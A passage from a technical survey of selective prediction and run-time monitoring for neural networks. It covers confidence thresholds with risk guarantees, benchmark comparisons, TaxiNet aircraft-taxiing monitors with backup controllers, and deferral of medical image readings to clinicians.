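Two years earlier, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) had instead started with a trained classifier and any confidence score for it. The user sets the highest acceptable selective risk, $r^*$, and a small allowed probability, $\delta$, of exceeding it. The algorithm then looks for the confidence threshold that gives the highest coverage within those limits.

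The error rate observed on labelled examples is not enough, because it may be low by luck. Suppose the system accepts $n$ held-out examples at some threshold and is wrong on $e$ of them. The algorithm computes an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

The left side is a binomial tail, the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors among $n$ independent examples if the true error rate is $b$. When $\delta'$ is small, so few errors would be very unlikely if the true error rate were above $b$.

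Trying many thresholds gives luck many chances, so the algorithm tries only a few and divides $\delta$ among them. It sorts the $m$ examples by confidence and repeatedly halves the range in which the best threshold could lie, which takes about $\log_2 m$ steps. With 1,000 examples there are ten steps. If the user sets $\delta$ at 5%, each step uses $\delta' = 0.5\%$. With a target of $r^* = 5\%$, the first three steps might go like this:

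| Examples accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 3.7% | Accept more |
| 750 | 30 | 4.0% | 6.2% | Accept fewer |
| 625 | 17 | 2.7% | 4.9% | Accept more |

At the second step, the observed error rate is below the target, but 30 errors in 750 are compatible with a true rate of 6%, so the algorithm makes the gate stricter. The third threshold meets the target with a coverage of 62.5%. The algorithm uses the remaining seven steps to search for a threshold that accepts slightly more inputs.

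The best-known result is on ImageNet, where Geifman and El-Yaniv counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five. They used about 25,000 images to set a threshold on the confidence score of a 50-layer classifier, then tested it on another 25,000. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate on accepted images to at most 2%, with 99.9% probability. The classifier accepted 59.35% of the test images and was wrong on 1.89% of those. When only its first choice counted, coverage at the same 2% target fell to 25.85%.

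The 99.9% is the probability, over random samples of the labelled images used to set the threshold, that the system's error rate meets the target. It is not the probability that any particular answer is right. The error rate is an average over all accepted images, so the system could be wrong on 10% of accepted images of cyclists and still meet a 2% target if cyclists are rare.

Confirming a very low error rate also takes a lot of data. With the ImageNet settings, the algorithm needs at least 476 accepted images with no errors to confirm a rate of 2%, and about 9,600 to confirm a rate of 0.1%.

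*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) applied the algorithm to 16 methods and found that not all of them met strict targets. The strictest target was a tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class. The best method's selective risk averaged about a third of that target, while the worst method's averaged three times the target. A likely reason is that the guarantee covers the bound the algorithm returns, which can be higher than the target if no threshold meets it. A user therefore has to check the returned bound before relying on the threshold.

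Newer methods give a different kind of guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) rewrites the condition that selective risk stay below $\alpha$ as a limit on an ordinary average:

$$E\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{wrong and accepted}\} - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{accepted}\}\big] \le 0$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$, each accepted error counts as 0.95 and each accepted right answer as −0.05, so the average is zero when one in twenty accepted answers is wrong. A stricter gate can raise this average by removing many right answers and few errors. Earlier proofs required the average to move in only one direction as the gate becomes stricter. The new proof requires the chosen threshold to be stable, meaning that a small change in the calibration data has little effect on the threshold.

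The simple 2017 design is still in use. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) applies it to diatoms, microscopic algae that indicate water quality. The system sets a target risk, scores each prediction by the classifier's temperature-scaled confidence, and passes doubtful specimens to a taxonomist.

### Does the selection head help?

SelectiveNet trains a predictor for selected inputs and learns a score that selects them. To separate the effects of these two changes, one can train SelectiveNet as usual, then ignore the selection head and accept answers based on the prediction head's largest class probability. Pugnana and colleagues describe this method as a 2023 proposal and include it in their benchmark. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) also reports that SelectiveNet performs better this way. If so, any benefit of joint training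 would come from the predictor, and the selection head would be the weak part.

The benchmark tested 18 methods on 20 collections of images and 24 tables of data, at coverages from 99% down to 70%. Pugnana and colleagues divided each method's selective risk by the error rate from always guessing the most common class on the same accepted cases, so that easy and hard tasks would be comparable. On tasks with more than two classes, these were the averages for the two best methods and the two worst:

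| Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks, average stated confidence | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, stated confidence | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Second model trained to rank cases by loss | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Second model trained to predict the loss | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The model in the last row resembles the monitor in Apple's patent, since it learns to predict the primary network's error from separate data. Its error ratio did not fall when the gate declined 30% of cases. Setting aside separate data also weakened the classifiers in the last two rows. They learned from only half the training examples and were already clearly worse at 99% coverage, where the gate has little effect.

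Most of the 18 methods were closer together than these extremes. The ensemble always ranked first, but at every coverage at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. ConfidNet and SelectiveNet with its own selection head each did significantly worse than the best methods in at least one comparison. SelectiveNet with stated confidence did not, but a variant trained with an extra penalty did, even with stated confidence.

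The benchmark also measured which cases each method declined. In seven datasets, the minority class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet reduced that class's share among accepted cases to an average of 37.5% of its original share. If 10% of loan applicants would default, this reduction would leave defaulters as under 4% of the accepted cases and about a quarter of the declined ones. Pugnana and colleagues warn that bank staff who review the declined cases might start to treat the referral itself as a sign of a bad applicant. Two methods designed for unbalanced classes kept the minority class's share among accepted cases roughly equal to its original share.

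### Under distribution shift

Stated confidence may do better on ordinary test images because they resemble the training images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* therefore compared failure detectors under several kinds of distribution shift. Some test images were artificially corrupted, some showed new varieties of the known classes or came from new settings, such as another hospital, and some showed classes for which the classifier had no label.

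The study measured selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. ConfidNet was the nearest to a separate monitor among the methods tested. These results are for small convolutional classifiers, with a third score that averages the stated confidence over 50 runs with dropout:

| Images | Stated confidence | Average with dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.3% |
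| Wildlife, changed conditions | 7.0% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Tissue | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Tissue, another hospital | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.0% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9% | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3% | 8.1% | 8.9% |

ConfidNet halved the selective risk on tissue images and still did better on tissue images from another hospital, but it more than doubled the risk on wildlife photographs. An engineer could not have known which result to expect without labelled images from the intended setting.

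On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet separated right answers from wrong ones better than the dropout average, as measured by ROC-AUC. But its selective risk was higher, because dropout had made the classifier more accurate. Making fewer errors lowers selective risk but doesn't in itself raise ROC-AUC.

This study did not include SelectiveNet, but it did include a related method called Deep Gamblers, which adds a "decline" output to the ordinary labels and trains them all together. Here too, the learned decline score was usually no better than the classifier's label probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the decline score gave an average selective risk of 9.0%. The same network's label probabilities, averaged with dropout, gave 6.6%, about the same as the 6.7% for a classifier trained in the usual way. On tissue images, the decline score was slightly better, at 0.41% against 0.43% for the label probabilities.

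The study also found that rounding can make stated confidence look worse than it is. A classifier's largest probability may be so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. Many images then tie for the highest confidence and can't be ranked against each other. For one large classifier on CIFAR-10, the ROC-AUC of stated confidence was 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. A monitor that scored 90% would therefore have seemed better than stated confidence only if the comparison used 32-bit numbers.

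No method was reliable on inputs completely unlike the training images. Pugnana and colleagues gave the classifiers images of random pixels, which a good gate should always decline. The best method, an ensemble scored by how uncertain its networks' outputs were, still accepted 22% of them on average. For one collection of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the noise. Only the ensemble and the second model trained to predict the loss, which had done badly on ordinary images, declined all of it.

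### The case for a learned selector

Learned monitors may still be useful despite these benchmark results, because a method that does worse on average can still be the best for a particular primary network. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) proved in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a second model can estimate a network's loss better than the network's own probabilities can if and only if the network is not multicalibrated. Multicalibration requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall.

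Suppose a network gives 1,000 road images a confidence of 90%, and 900 of its answers are right. It is calibrated on these images as a whole, but it is right on 95% of the 750 taken by day and only 75% of the 250 taken at night. Its confidence cannot separate the two groups, and temperature scaling gives both the same new value. A monitor that can detect darkness can rank the daytime images higher. A gate that must decline a quarter of the images could then decline the night images and avoid 62 or 63 of the 100 errors, instead of about 25 if it declined images at random.

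Gollakota and colleagues found in experiments that second models helped more when the primary network's multicalibration error was larger. This may explain the mixed benchmark results, since a monitor can add little to a classifier that is already well calibrated within the subgroups the monitor can recognize. When a monitor does find a miscalibrated subgroup, engineers may be able to correct the primary network directly instead of relying on the monitor.

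Correcting or replacing the primary network can matter more than the choice of monitor. On the tissue images from another hospital, ConfidNet reduced the small classifier's average selective risk from 14.3% to 13.2%. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* also tested a larger classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and using only that classifier's own confidence scores gave 6.3%. On the ordinary wildlife photographs, however, the larger classifier did worse than the small one.

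The most convincing recent designs use the stated confidence as a starting point. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* uses it to guide the training of SelectiveNet's selection head, and reports lower selective risk than the original SelectiveNet at every coverage, especially at low coverage. RED and CANARY also adjust the stated confidence instead of replacing it. Rabanser and Papernot tested another kind of joint training, self-adaptive training, in which the network's own predictions gradually modify the labels it learns from. This improved the ranking slightly, but less than an ensemble of five networks did.

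Some errors are impossible for any selector to predict. If experts disagree about whether a blurred photograph shows a cat or a dog, no score can predict which label the test set uses. Rabanser and Papernot found that classifiers fell further short of a perfect ranking on the CIFAR images whose labels people disagreed about most. A monitor can learn that such images are risky, but more training will not help it identify which individual answers are wrong.

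The benchmarks also provide little evidence about networks that output a steering angle or a robot movement, because both large comparisons used only classifiers. For such networks, the concrete-strength test suggests that a learned selector can be more accurate than repeated runs with dropout and require much less computation.

### Declining in a control loop

Selective prediction treats each input as a separate draw from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a bank assessing loans, because declining to score one applicant does not change who applies next. The bank can set its target coverage by how many applications its staff have time to review.

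In a vehicle, the decision at one moment changes the next input. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggested that a driving network could recognize a situation it cannot handle, disengage in advance and alert the driver. They preferred a target risk to Chow's rule partly because it is hard to quantify the harm of disengaging an autopilot. That harm still exists when a target risk leaves it out of the calculation.

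Two systems with the same coverage and selective risk can differ in how their abstentions are spread over time. A car that makes a decision every 40 milliseconds makes 90,000 an hour, so at 90% coverage it abstains on 9,000 of them. If these are single frames spread over the hour, the car can reuse the previous map each time and lose almost nothing. If they are consecutive, the car has no usable map for six minutes.

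The guarantees assume independent examples, so a calibration set of 25,000 video frames from a few drives provides much less evidence than 25,000 unrelated photographs. If the car acts on one wrong output and drifts toward the edge of the road, the next images come from a position that may be rare in the calibration data. The error rate measured on recorded images then no longer describes the error rate while driving.

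A fallback can also cause the monitor to keep rejecting the primary network's output. If the car stops in front of a scene that the monitor scores poorly, the next image shows the same scene and gets the same poor score. The drone that flew between trees avoided this by moving sideways or vertically to get a better view.

Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the features SelectiveNet learned through joint training and found that declined images of different classes were mixed together, whereas a standard network kept them fairly well apart. They suggest that SelectiveNet saves capacity by not learning to distinguish images it will decline. This is efficient if a person or another controller takes over. But if the car slows down and keeps driving on the same network's output, as the Navlab did, it will be relying on the predictor for the inputs that its training neglected.

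## Aircraft taxiing with a monitor and a backup controller

A taxiing aircraft can stop when its monitor raises an alarm, but it may cross the edge of the runway before its brakes take full effect. How early the alarm must come depends on the aircraft's speed, position and direction. Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway.

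### From the wing camera to the steering

TaxiNet takes images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes its two outputs. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for the same task with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. This network passes its estimates to a conventional controller, which steers the aircraft.

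If the network estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline when it is 8 metres away, the controller steers straight ahead. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that conventional safety monitors often assume the estimated position is correct, so they may not help.

Aviation authorities also expect evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing unintended. Cofer (2020) argues in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that engineers cannot give this evidence for a trained network, because they cannot trace anything in its code to a requirement. The alternative is run-time assurance, in which engineers leave the network unproven and surround it with monitors and a backup that can take control from it.

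### Four monitors and three commands

Collins Aerospace and three research partners built such a system on Boeing's taxiing platform, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. It has four monitors:

| Monitor | What it reads | What it is for | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Satellite-based velocity | Preferred estimate of cross-track error | No |
| Computer vision | Edges and patterns in the camera image | Estimate when GPS is missing or less accurate | No |
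| Inertial | Acceleration | Estimate when the other two are unavailable | No |
| Confidence | TaxiNet's input image | Check that the image resembles the training data | Yes |

A program called the monitor selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, receives the result and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. The engineers generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that the code meets them.

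The slow command reduces the stopping distance. It also allows time for TaxiNet's estimate to improve and the monitors' certainty to increase, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

The neural monitor has a smaller role than the monitors in earlier sections. Its score helps decide whether the aircraft may resume after slowing or halting. This use seems sensible for the monitor that is hardest to verify, because the other three can still trigger a stop if the neural monitor wrongly accepts an image.

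Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, describe a neural monitor that they built into a taxiing prototype. It is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into $\kappa$ numbers, $z_1, \dots, z_\kappa$. Training pushes these numbers towards a bell curve centred on zero, so common kinds of image tend to have values near zero. The confidence score is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{\kappa} e^{-z_i^2/2}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

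The score for two numbers is 1 if both are 0, about 0.61 if both are 1, and about 0.14 if both are 2. Byun and Rayadurgam computed scores for an ordinary view, the end of the runway, a stretch with skid marks and the runway's edge. Scenes that were more common in the training data generally scored higher. The researchers published no detection rates.

For the full demonstration, Cofer's team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and ran at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is evidence that an alarm leads to the right response, but a few chosen runs can't establish a failure rate.

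Checking TaxiNet against a GPS estimate requires less accuracy than steering the aircraft with one. A 2-metre error would violate Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement, but a monitor with that error could still detect that an aircraft was approaching an edge 10 metres from the centreline.

### How early the alarm must come

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots, or 12.9 metres per second, on a wet runway at dusk. The hazard is that the aircraft goes off the side of the runway.

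Let $v$ be the aircraft's speed, $t$ the delay between the start of the drift and the start of braking, and $a$ the deceleration. The aircraft covers $vt$ during the delay and $v^2/2a$ while braking. If it holds a course at an angle $\theta$ to the centreline, its sideways movement before it stops is

$$\sin\theta\left(vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)$$

With an angle of 5 degrees and brakes that take 2 metres per second off the speed each second, this gives:

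| Speed | Delay | Distance covered | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1 second | 11 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 3 seconds | 21 m | 1.9 m |
| 12.9 m/s | 1 second | 54 m | 4.7 m |
| 12.9 m/s | 3 seconds | 80 m | 7.0 m |

Suppose the drift starts 4 metres from the centreline and the runway's edge is 10 metres from the centreline. The aircraft stops in time in the first three cases. In the fourth, it stops 11 metres from the centreline, off the runway, although the monitor detected the failure and the brakes worked.

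Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay and quadruples the braking distance. A threshold that gives enough warning at 5 metres per second may therefore give too little at 25 knots (about 13 metres per second). The contingency manager accounts for this by predicting where the aircraft would stop, provided that the position estimate and the assumed braking are right.

An earlier alarm can also allow a better fallback. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues note that the backup may be able to keep the vehicle operating if a problem is detected early, but may only be able to bring it to a safe state if the problem is detected late. They propose simulating the vehicle slightly ahead of real time to find dangerous commands before they take effect. This requires a second copy of the neural controller and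 an accurate model of the vehicle, which may not exist.

### Predicting departures from the runway

A monitor can also learn to predict danger directly. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) trained a second network to predict from a camera image whether an aircraft steered by a version of TaxiNet would leave the runway. The aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second in X-Plane, a realistic flight simulator.

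The researchers labeled the images by working out which combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover would lead the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. Simulating about a million runs one by one would have taken an estimated 70 days. Instead, they trained a network to find the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states, and the whole calculation took about 15 hours.

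These labels differ from labels based on TaxiNet's error. From some positions the estimate was far off but the aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway, while from others a small error grew until the aircraft left it. At one airport, TaxiNet followed a marking at the side of the runway by day as though it were the centreline. At night the marking was too dark to see, and an aircraft starting from the same position taxied correctly.

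Disagreement among five versions of TaxiNet was a poor substitute for these labels, because all five gave similar wrong estimates in some dangerous positions and disagreed in some safe ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained the monitor on 240,000 morning and night images from three runways. To set the threshold, they used a separate set of images that they knew to be unsafe and chose a value that would flag 99.5% of them. The result was a failure score of only 0.019, compared with the usual 0.5. They then tested both thresholds on evening images, including some from two runways that the monitor had never seen. These are the results under clear skies at three of the five airports:

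| Airport | Unsafe images caught at 0.5 | Accuracy at 0.5 | Unsafe images caught at 0.019 | Accuracy at 0.019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, in training | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Newark, new | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco, new | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

With the lower threshold, the monitor caught 99.2% of unsafe images across all five runways. It fell short of 99.5% because the calibration images included no evening scenes and no images of the two new runways. At San Francisco, more than a quarter of the monitor's classifications were wrong, nearly all of them false alarms. When Chakraborty and colleagues added test images to the calibration set, the monitor caught 99.5% of unsafe images, but its average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.3%.

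The monitor was tested with two fallbacks. One steered by a noisy GPS position instead of TaxiNet's estimate. The other slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for every flagged image, until the monitor accepted an image or the aircraft stopped. Slowing down reduced the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. The monitor slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles per second, which was still fast enough.

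More than half of the dangerous starting states remained dangerous even though the monitor caught nearly all unsafe images, probably in part because the braking is gentle. At 25 flagged images per second, the aircraft slows by only 0.25 metres per second each second, so it needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. With the brakes in the earlier example, it would stop in about 6 metres. If the second calculation also covered only ten seconds, some of the improvement may be departures that were delayed until after that period. Some starting states were also so close to the edge that no alarm could have helped.

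### Keeping the backup within reach

One solution is to keep the aircraft out of states from which the backup controller cannot recover. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that makes two plans at every step. The first plan continues the task, and the second brings the aircraft to a state where it can remain safe without the neural network, such as a standstill on the runway.

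Both plans must begin with the same command, so the aircraft can still follow either one after carrying it out. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the controller follows the backup plan it made one step earlier, so it doesn't have to plan from an estimate the monitor has flagged as unreliable.

In the X-Plane test, the position network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the simulated weather could turn to rain or snow during a run. The monitor was an autoencoder that scored each image by its reconstruction error. The controller could tolerate errors from the position network of up to 1.3 metres or 7 degrees, and the monitor had to detect larger ones. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

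Because successive images from one run are not independent, Sinha and colleagues took only one score from each calibration run in which the position network failed, at the moment its error first exceeded the limit. The method needs at least 100 such runs to limit missed failures to 1%.

The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The rate of missed failures stayed within the chosen limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when that limit was 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left it. The remaining stops were unnecessary for safety, even where the position error had exceeded its limit.

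### When stopping is dangerous

Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that used a camera to land. A drone cannot stop controlling itself in midair, so if the camera system failed, the safe course was to climb away. The controller therefore kept an escape route open throughout the descent. Another controller, which assumed the camera would keep working, crashed the drone.

In a second simulation, the fallback was to land, but the drone had to cross a strip of unsafe ground, such as a busy road. The controller slowed the drone before the strip and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until the drone could reach one on the far side. A controller that looked for a landing place only after the failure landed the drone on the unsafe ground. Both simulations gave the drone a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning, not the detection.

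In other cases, doing nothing is dangerous. Cofer lists collision avoidance, landing and take-off as further problems for the project. If a gate withholds an avoidance manoeuvre, the aircraft continues towards another aircraft, so the design for collision avoidance includes a baseline avoidance function as a backup. During take-off, braking is safe only while enough runway remains, so the right fallback changes within seconds.

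In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe an industry standard for run-time assurance that makes this a general requirement. For every condition in which the primary system may operate, designers need a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or prohibit operation in that condition.

### Chattering

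A score close to the threshold can make the gate switch back and forth, which engineers call chattering. For example, if a gate withholds TaxiNet's estimate at failure scores of 0.6 or more, and six successive images score 0.58, 0.62, 0.57, 0.61, 0.56 and 0.63, the gate switches five times in a fifth of a second. If TaxiNet puts the aircraft 1 metre left of the centreline and GPS puts it 1 metre right, each switch reverses the steering.

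The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. The gate could hand control to the backup at 0.6 and return it only when the score falls below 0.4. With the same six scores, the gate would switch to the backup at the second image and not switch back. Biondi and colleagues include hysteresis in their design because frequent switching can make a vehicle unstable.

A minimum hold time has a similar effect. The backup keeps control for a set period, such as three seconds, regardless of the score. Both methods reduce coverage, because the backup stays in control for some images on which the primary network was right. Sinha and colleagues' controller never switches back, so it doesn't chatter, but a single false alarm ends the run.

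Designers can also have the monitor wait for several high scores before it raises the alarm, but this delays braking. At 25 images per second, the fifth image arrives 0.16 seconds after the first, and an aircraft at 25 knots moves 2 metres in that time. Longer waits soon use up the margin in the stopping calculation. It is usually safer for the gate to withhold quickly and resume slowly.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) suggests responding in stages when the threshold is breached. The system first faces limits on what it may do, then switches to a conservative policy if the breach persists, and needs a person's approval if the risk stays high.

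### When both networks fail on the same images

Suppose the primary network fails once in 1,000 cases and the monitor misses one failure in 100. In a million cases the primary network fails 1,000 times and the monitor misses 10 of those failures, so the system fails once in 100,000 cases.

This multiplication is right only if the monitor misses one in 100 of the failures that occur in use. Engineers may have measured its miss rate on different ones. Low sun, for example, could cause some of the primary network's failures and also blind the monitor, which reads the same camera. Here the monitor misses all failures with such a shared cause and one in 100 of the rest:

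| Share of failures with a shared cause | Missed failures per million cases | System failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | about 60 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 20% | 208 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If only one failure in 20 has a shared cause, the system is six times less reliable than the multiplication predicts. In the last row, the monitor is worthless. Testing both networks together avoids the assumption that their failures are independent, but showing with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent cases without a system failure.

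Errors often share a cause. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle in murky water, where a blurred sonar image may make the detector miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there or misjudge its distance. They conclude that errors within one component are almost always correlated, and propose learning the dependencies from training data and simulations instead of multiplying probabilities.

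In Chakraborty and colleagues' taxiing tests, one runway had yellow lines that caused TaxiNet to fail. The monitor predicted these failures poorly because none of its training runways had yellow lines.

Weather can also weaken a monitor. In *An Evaluation of “Crash Prediction Networks” (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Nair, Shafaei and colleagues trained a network to predict crashes in a driving simulator from ten successive camera images and the car's proposed action. It caught 75% of unsafe cases in clear weather but 45% in rain. A simpler version that used one image caught 57% in clear weather and 69% in rain, but more than half of its alarms in rain were false. If rain also causes the driving network to make more mistakes, a miss rate measured in clear weather is far too optimistic.

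The Collins Aerospace design benefits from using different sensors, because glare does not directly affect GPS or acceleration measurements. But the computer-vision monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from a GPS or computer-vision estimate. One wrong camera reading of the centreline could therefore cause errors in both of the other monitors.

Both networks may fail together by chance, but a deliberate attack makes this even more likely because an attacker who can influence the input may be able to deceive both at once. Failure rates measured on ordinary images cannot be used to estimate this risk. Biondi and colleagues limit the damage by isolating the backup in a separate, certified part of the software, with its own access to simpler sensors. An attacker who takes over the neural networks cannot directly control the steering and brakes, because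 only that isolated part can operate them.

### How aviation standards treat monitors

The standards organisation ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017, for drones with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. In 1998, control engineers had already proposed the basic idea of protecting a high-performance controller with a simple, trustworthy one.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe the planned second edition, which names a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. If an error in that function could be catastrophic, the monitor must meet the most demanding level.

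This standard is hard for a neural monitor to meet, because the objection to certifying the primary network applies to it as well. Cofer also asks whether a monitor and backup can be easier to verify than the network they protect. Biondi and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that detecting a faulty command may be much simpler than computing a correct one, so a small neural monitor might be possible to test thoroughly or verify formally. That is plausible for a command that would obviously take the aircraft off the runway, but less so for an estimate that is wrong by 2 metres, because a monitor with only the camera image would have to solve much the same problem as TaxiNet.

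In 2026, Dario and colleagues described safety standards for machine learning as evolving. The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks developers to define the conditions in which a network is meant to work, such as places, weather and times of day. It also stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues treat monitoring for those conditions and monitoring for unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks, and add a third for signs that the network is about to be wrong.

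For TaxiNet, the first kind could reject taxiing at night, the second an unfamiliar pattern of skid marks, and the third an ordinary view on which TaxiNet makes an error. The first kind is not enough, because the side marking caused errors by day but not at night. A rule against taxiing at night would therefore have let the aircraft continue in the more dangerous condition and stopped it in the safer one.

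Dario and colleagues' experiment with landing images measured which images the monitors rejected, but no controller acted on the alarms. The failure rates for taxiing come from a flight simulator, so they do not include faults in real cameras, brakes or GPS receivers.

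## Medical images: accepting the AI's reading or deferring to a clinician

When a hospital's monitor rejects an AI's reading, the fallback is a clinician who looks at the same image and may also get it wrong. By contrast, when an aircraft's monitor raises an alarm, braking is usually safe whatever the camera network estimated. Deferral, which means handing a case to a person or another model, therefore depends on the accuracy of both the primary network and the clinician. Selective prediction methods such as SelectiveNet account only for the primary network's accuracy.

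### Comparing the network with the clinician

Suppose a network is 70% confident in its reading of an X-ray, this confidence is calibrated, and clinicians are right on 60% of X-rays like this one. A gate that requires 90% confidence sends the case to a clinician. Over 1,000 such X-rays, clinicians would make 400 errors and the network 300, so deferring adds 100 errors and requires clinicians to read all 1,000. On another kind of X-ray, the network might be 95% confident and clinicians right 99% of the time. The same gate accepts the network's reading, although deferring would reduce the errors per 1,000 X-rays from 50 to 10.

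In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training a model to take account of the person it defers to. At every deferral rate, their model was more accurate than one that learned to decline cases without regard to who would handle them.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when only errors count, the best rule is to defer if

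$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x) \le P(M=Y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $Y$ is the correct label and $M$ is the expert's answer. The left side is the best chance any classifier could have of being right from the image alone, and the right side is the expert's chance of being right. In the first example, 70% is more than 60%, so the system accepts the network's reading. The expert's chance may be higher because the expert has information missing from the image, such as the patient's history.

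Chow's rule gives the same answer once the cost of withholding includes the clinician's mistakes. As before, $p$ is the network's probability of error and $C_e$ the cost of an error. If $q$ is the clinician's probability of error on this image and $C_t$ the cost of the clinician's time, deferring costs $q\,C_e + C_t$ on average, so the gate should accept when

$$p < q + \frac{C_t}{C_e}$$

If an error costs as much as 20 readings, $C_t/C_e$ is 5%. In the second example, $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 1%, so the limit is 6% and the gate should accept the network's reading after all. If an error costs as much as 100 readings, the limit falls to 2% and the gate should defer. The correct limit for $p$ also varies from image to image because $q$ does.

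Choosing one reader also wastes some information. Suppose the question is yes or no, and the 70%-accurate network and the 60%-accurate clinician make errors independently. They agree on 54% of the images and are right on 78% of those. When they disagree, the network is right 61% of the time. The network's answer is the better guess in both cases, but a hospital that obtained both readings could reserve further testing for the patients on whom they disagree.

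### How CoDoC chooses which scores to defer

Researchers at Google and DeepMind built a deferral system called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and the final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The primary network reads an image and gives a disease score from 0 to 1. A second component, the "deferral AI", uses that score to decide whether to accept the network's result or defer to a clinician.

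The deferral AI consists of a few smooth curves fitted to past cases, rather than a neural network, and its only input is the score. CoDoC therefore does the job of a monitor network with much simpler statistics.

To fit the curves, engineers need the network's score for each past case, a clinician's opinion and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result. They do not need the images. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) points out that a hospital can therefore use CoDoC with a commercial product whose inner workings it cannot see. This is useful in medicine because regulators often require an approved network to stay unchanged.

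The aim is to raise a weighted sum of two rates. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on sensitivity and $1-\lambda$ the weight on specificity, and suppose that the network flags disease at scores of $\theta$ or more. Deferring changes the result only when the clinician disagrees with the network, so the advantage of deferring at score $z$ is

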